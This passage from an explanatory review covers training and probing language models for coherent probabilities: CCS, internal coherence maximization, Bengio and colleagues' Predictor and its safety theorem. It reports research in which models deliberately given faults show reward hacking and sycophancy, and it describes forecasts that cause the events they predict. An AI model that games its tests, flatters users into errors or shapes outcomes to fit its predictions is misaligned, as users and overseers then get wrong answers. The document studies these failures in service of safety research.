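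Kim and colleagues acknowledge that less drift does not guarantee better calibration. For example, a model that is always certain of option C never drifts. They also prove that a small training loss implies little drift, but the proof assumes that training makes the early and late probabilities nearly equal. The experiment compares repeated answers to one question, so it does not directly test consistency across paraphrases or conjunctions.

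### Looking for truth inside the model

The methods so far change the model. *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, leaves it alone and trains only a probe on its activations. The aim is to find out what the model takes to be true, even when its written answers are wrong, without labelling any claims as true or false. If the probe gives a claim the probability *q* and its negation the probability *r*, the loss is

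$$(q + r - 1)^2 + \min(q, r)^2.$$

The first term penalises incoherence. It would be zero for a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, so the second term favours confident outputs. The pair 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01.

This second term serves as the anchor, but it doesn't depend on whether the claims are true. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a loss of zero, so a probe that gets every claim backwards has the same loss as one that gets every claim right. The term also penalizes correct probabilities for uncertain claims. For a fair coin, the correct probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, which have the highest loss of any coherent pair.

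A more serious difficulty is that many features besides truth reverse when a claim is negated. For example, a probe that tracks whether most people believe a statement would give a high number to "Napoleon was unusually short", a popular mistake, and a low number to its negation, which would satisfy the loss. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss. In the paper's experiments, the method often found whatever feature was most prominent in the prompt, such as a fictional character's stated opinion, instead of the model's knowledge.

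In *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, Hess and Levine propose extending CCS to many related claims, several wordings of each, and probes at several layers of the model. Their incoherence term is the distance from all of the probes' answers to the nearest coherent set of answers. For one claim and its negation, twice the squared distance equals the first term of the CCS loss. They suggest that each probe might pick up a different internal heuristic. If the heuristics agree, the model could be said to have a belief about the claim, and if they conflict, it may have none.

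Adding more claims rules out more false candidates. For example, what most people believe may well violate the conjunction rule, as answers to the Linda problem do, and a probe that tracks those beliefs would then get a higher loss. But a fictional character's opinions can be wrong and still perfectly coherent, so a probe that tracks such opinions would pass no matter how many claims were added.

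Hess and Levine also note that some measures of incoherence favour extreme answers even without a decisiveness term. Suppose the probe's outputs for a claim and its negation each contain random noise with standard deviation *S* on the log-odds scale. If the distance is binary KL divergence, the average penalty is approximately

$$\frac{S^2\, p(1-p)}{2}.$$

With *S* = 0.5, the penalty is 0.031 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.011 when *p* is 0.9. The same noise moves a probability near 0 or 1 less than one near 0.5, so a noisy probe can lower its loss by becoming more confident. This could be useful for finding settled facts, but it biases probability estimates for uncertain claims.

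*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) introduces *internal coherence maximization*, which searches for labels instead of training a probe. Given unlabelled examples, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, the algorithm looks for the set of labels that makes each label easy for the model to predict from all the others. It subtracts points for logical contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to one problem. Without this penalty, labelling every solution "correct" would score well, because identical labels are easy to predict. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels the algorithm has chosen.

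This method did as well as training on correct labels in tests of mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness. That is much better than one would expect from coherence alone, probably because the pretrained model already represented these concepts well and drew on them when predicting the labels from one another. The method did no better than guessing when the labels reflected an arbitrary, invented preference for poems that mention the sun. It also produces yes-or-no labels, so it does not by itself give probabilities that can be combined into a joint probability.

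### The Scientist AI Predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system designed around coherent probabilities. This system, the Predictor, would estimate the probability of statements without pursuing goals of its own. The proposal treats every statement in natural language as a variable that is either true or false. Given a question *y* and some context *x*, the Predictor estimates the probability of *y* that follows from a prior distribution and a fixed set of data.

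Training text mostly records what people said, which may be false. The design therefore converts "the bridge is safe" into "the bridge company wrote that the bridge is safe" unless the statement comes from a source such as a direct measurement or a proof. The Predictor then has to infer whether the bridge is safe, since that fact is unobserved.

The probability that a bridge is safe can be very different from the probability that a company called it safe. Suppose the bridge has a prior probability of 0.5 of being safe, and the company would call it safe whether or not it was. After the company does so, the probability that it made the statement is 1, but the probability that the bridge is safe is still 0.5, even if the company repeats itself a hundred times. If an independent inspector would call a safe bridge safe with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one safe with probability 0.2, her favourable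 report raises the probability that the bridge is safe to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. A model that imitates text might instead learn to output that the bridge is safe because the claim appears in so many documents.

The Predictor can answer a question directly, or a second component, the Explainer, can propose statements that bear on it. For a mathematical conjecture, these might describe the outline of a proof. The Predictor then judges the question in light of each proposal and averages the results, roughly as

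$$Q(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} Q(y \mid x, z_j),$$

where $z_1, \ldots, z_m$ are sampled explanations. By the law of total probability, the direct and averaged answers should agree if the samples appear as often as their probabilities imply. Potash's test measures this gap in models that have had no such training.

The paper sets several requirements for training:

- The data must keep facts separate from reports.
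- When someone asserts *X*, the Explainer must include "*X* is true" among the possible explanations of the report, so that the Predictor gets practice at judging the claim itself.
- The loss must be lowest when the Predictor's answers equal the probabilities that follow from the prior and the data.
- Nobody may select or reward a Predictor for what happens after people act on its answers.

The last requirement matters because a prediction can make itself true. If customers see a model's forecast that their bank will probably fail, they may withdraw their money, and the bank may fail as a result. A model rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts could learn to make alarming ones that cause the events they predict. Under the proposed rules, later events can enter training only as ordinary data for a future run.

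### What Bengio and colleagues prove

With enough computation, and under the paper's assumptions, the Predictor's answers about observable statements converge to the probabilities that follow from the prior and the data. Those probabilities may be wrong if the data are misleading or the prior is bad. Bengio and colleagues call answers "honest" if they follow from the evidence and not from the effects the answers would have, so an honest Predictor can still make mistakes.

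The safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

*R* is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group when all possible Predictors are grouped by their loss. *C* limits how much training can increase that fraction. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 1,000, the bound would be one in a thousand, but the theorem doesn't give values for *R* or *C*. The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and the argument for a small *C* is that training doesn't reward causing such harm. The result also doesn't cover misuse or harm from honest errors.

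The paper presents a design with proofs, but important parts of the design do not exist yet. It gives requirements for converting text into facts and reports but no finished algorithm. The researchers also say that practical tests are needed to show whether a model would learn to judge "*X* is true" in informal subjects, where almost all the evidence is reports.

### Whether consistency carries over

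Nobody can train a model on every set of claims that users might ask about, so training is useful only if the consistency carries over to sets the model wasn't trained on. Learning to satisfy some logical relations doesn't guarantee that a model will satisfy others. A model trained on negations and paraphrases might assign a probability of 0.30 to a storm, 0.70 to no storm, and 0.35 to a storm in which the ferry stays in port. The first two probabilities correctly sum to 1, but the third violates the conjunction rule, because a storm in which the ferry stays in port can't be more probable than a storm.

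The existing experiments mostly test new questions with the same relation. The reduced drift on AI2-ARC and TinyMMLU is one such result, and Calanzone and colleagues tested similar facts. Andrews also cites Qiu and colleagues, who trained models to copy the predictions of a Bayesian model and found gains on new tasks. This result is more encouraging because updating on evidence is a general skill, but a model could learn it and still give different answers to two wordings of the same question.

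Training a model to follow some consistency rules may make it violate others more often. ArbitrageForecaster, which corrects a model's answers without training it, more than doubled violations of the product rule when it corrected negations. A direct test would train a model only on negations and paraphrases, then measure its violations of the product rule and the law of total probability on new subjects in separate sessions. It would also need a comparison model that received the same amount of training on outcomes alone, since that can reduce violations too.

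### Errors that become harder to notice

Inconsistent answers are often a useful warning. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 for one wording of a false claim and 0.5 for another, a user who asks both questions knows that at least one answer is wrong. If training moves both answers to 0.7, the total squared error falls from 1.06 to 0.98. The answers are then slightly more accurate overall, but they still rate the false claim as likely, and the user can no longer detect the error by comparing them.

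Related evidence comes from training that rewards agreement in a broader sense. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency methods, such as training a model on its own most confident answers, on a total of 108 open-weight models that they had deliberately given one of four faults. The methods usually reduced *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in a test to score well) and harmful behaviour that had spread from a narrow set of bad examples. The most effective methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs. But every method made sycophancy worse more often than better. Sycophancy fell in 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

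The sycophancy test used arithmetic questions in which, for example, a user might claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6, and ask whether that is right. A model that reliably agrees with the user gives consistent answers across samples, so training it for consistency can strengthen the error.

Africa and Mani prove a simple version of this for methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Selection increases errors if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and 40% of those are wrong, while only 20% of the low-scoring answers are wrong. A random answer is wrong 30% of the time. The top-scoring answer of three has a high score with probability 7/8, so it is wrong 37.5% of the time.

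Selection explained only part of the experimental results. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers without selecting any accounted for much of the reduction in the other faults, while selecting and refining answers contributed to the rise in sycophancy. None of the seven methods enforced the laws of probability, so the percentages don't apply to the losses described here. The mechanism could still apply whenever a model's most stable answers are also its worst.

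As a precaution, developers can leave some relations out of training and use them only for testing. For example, violations of the law of total probability can still reveal mistakes in a model trained on negations and paraphrases. But no consistency test can detect an error when all the model's probabilities fit together, as when it is confident in a false claim and in everything that follows from it. Only outcomes or outside evidence can expose that kind of error.
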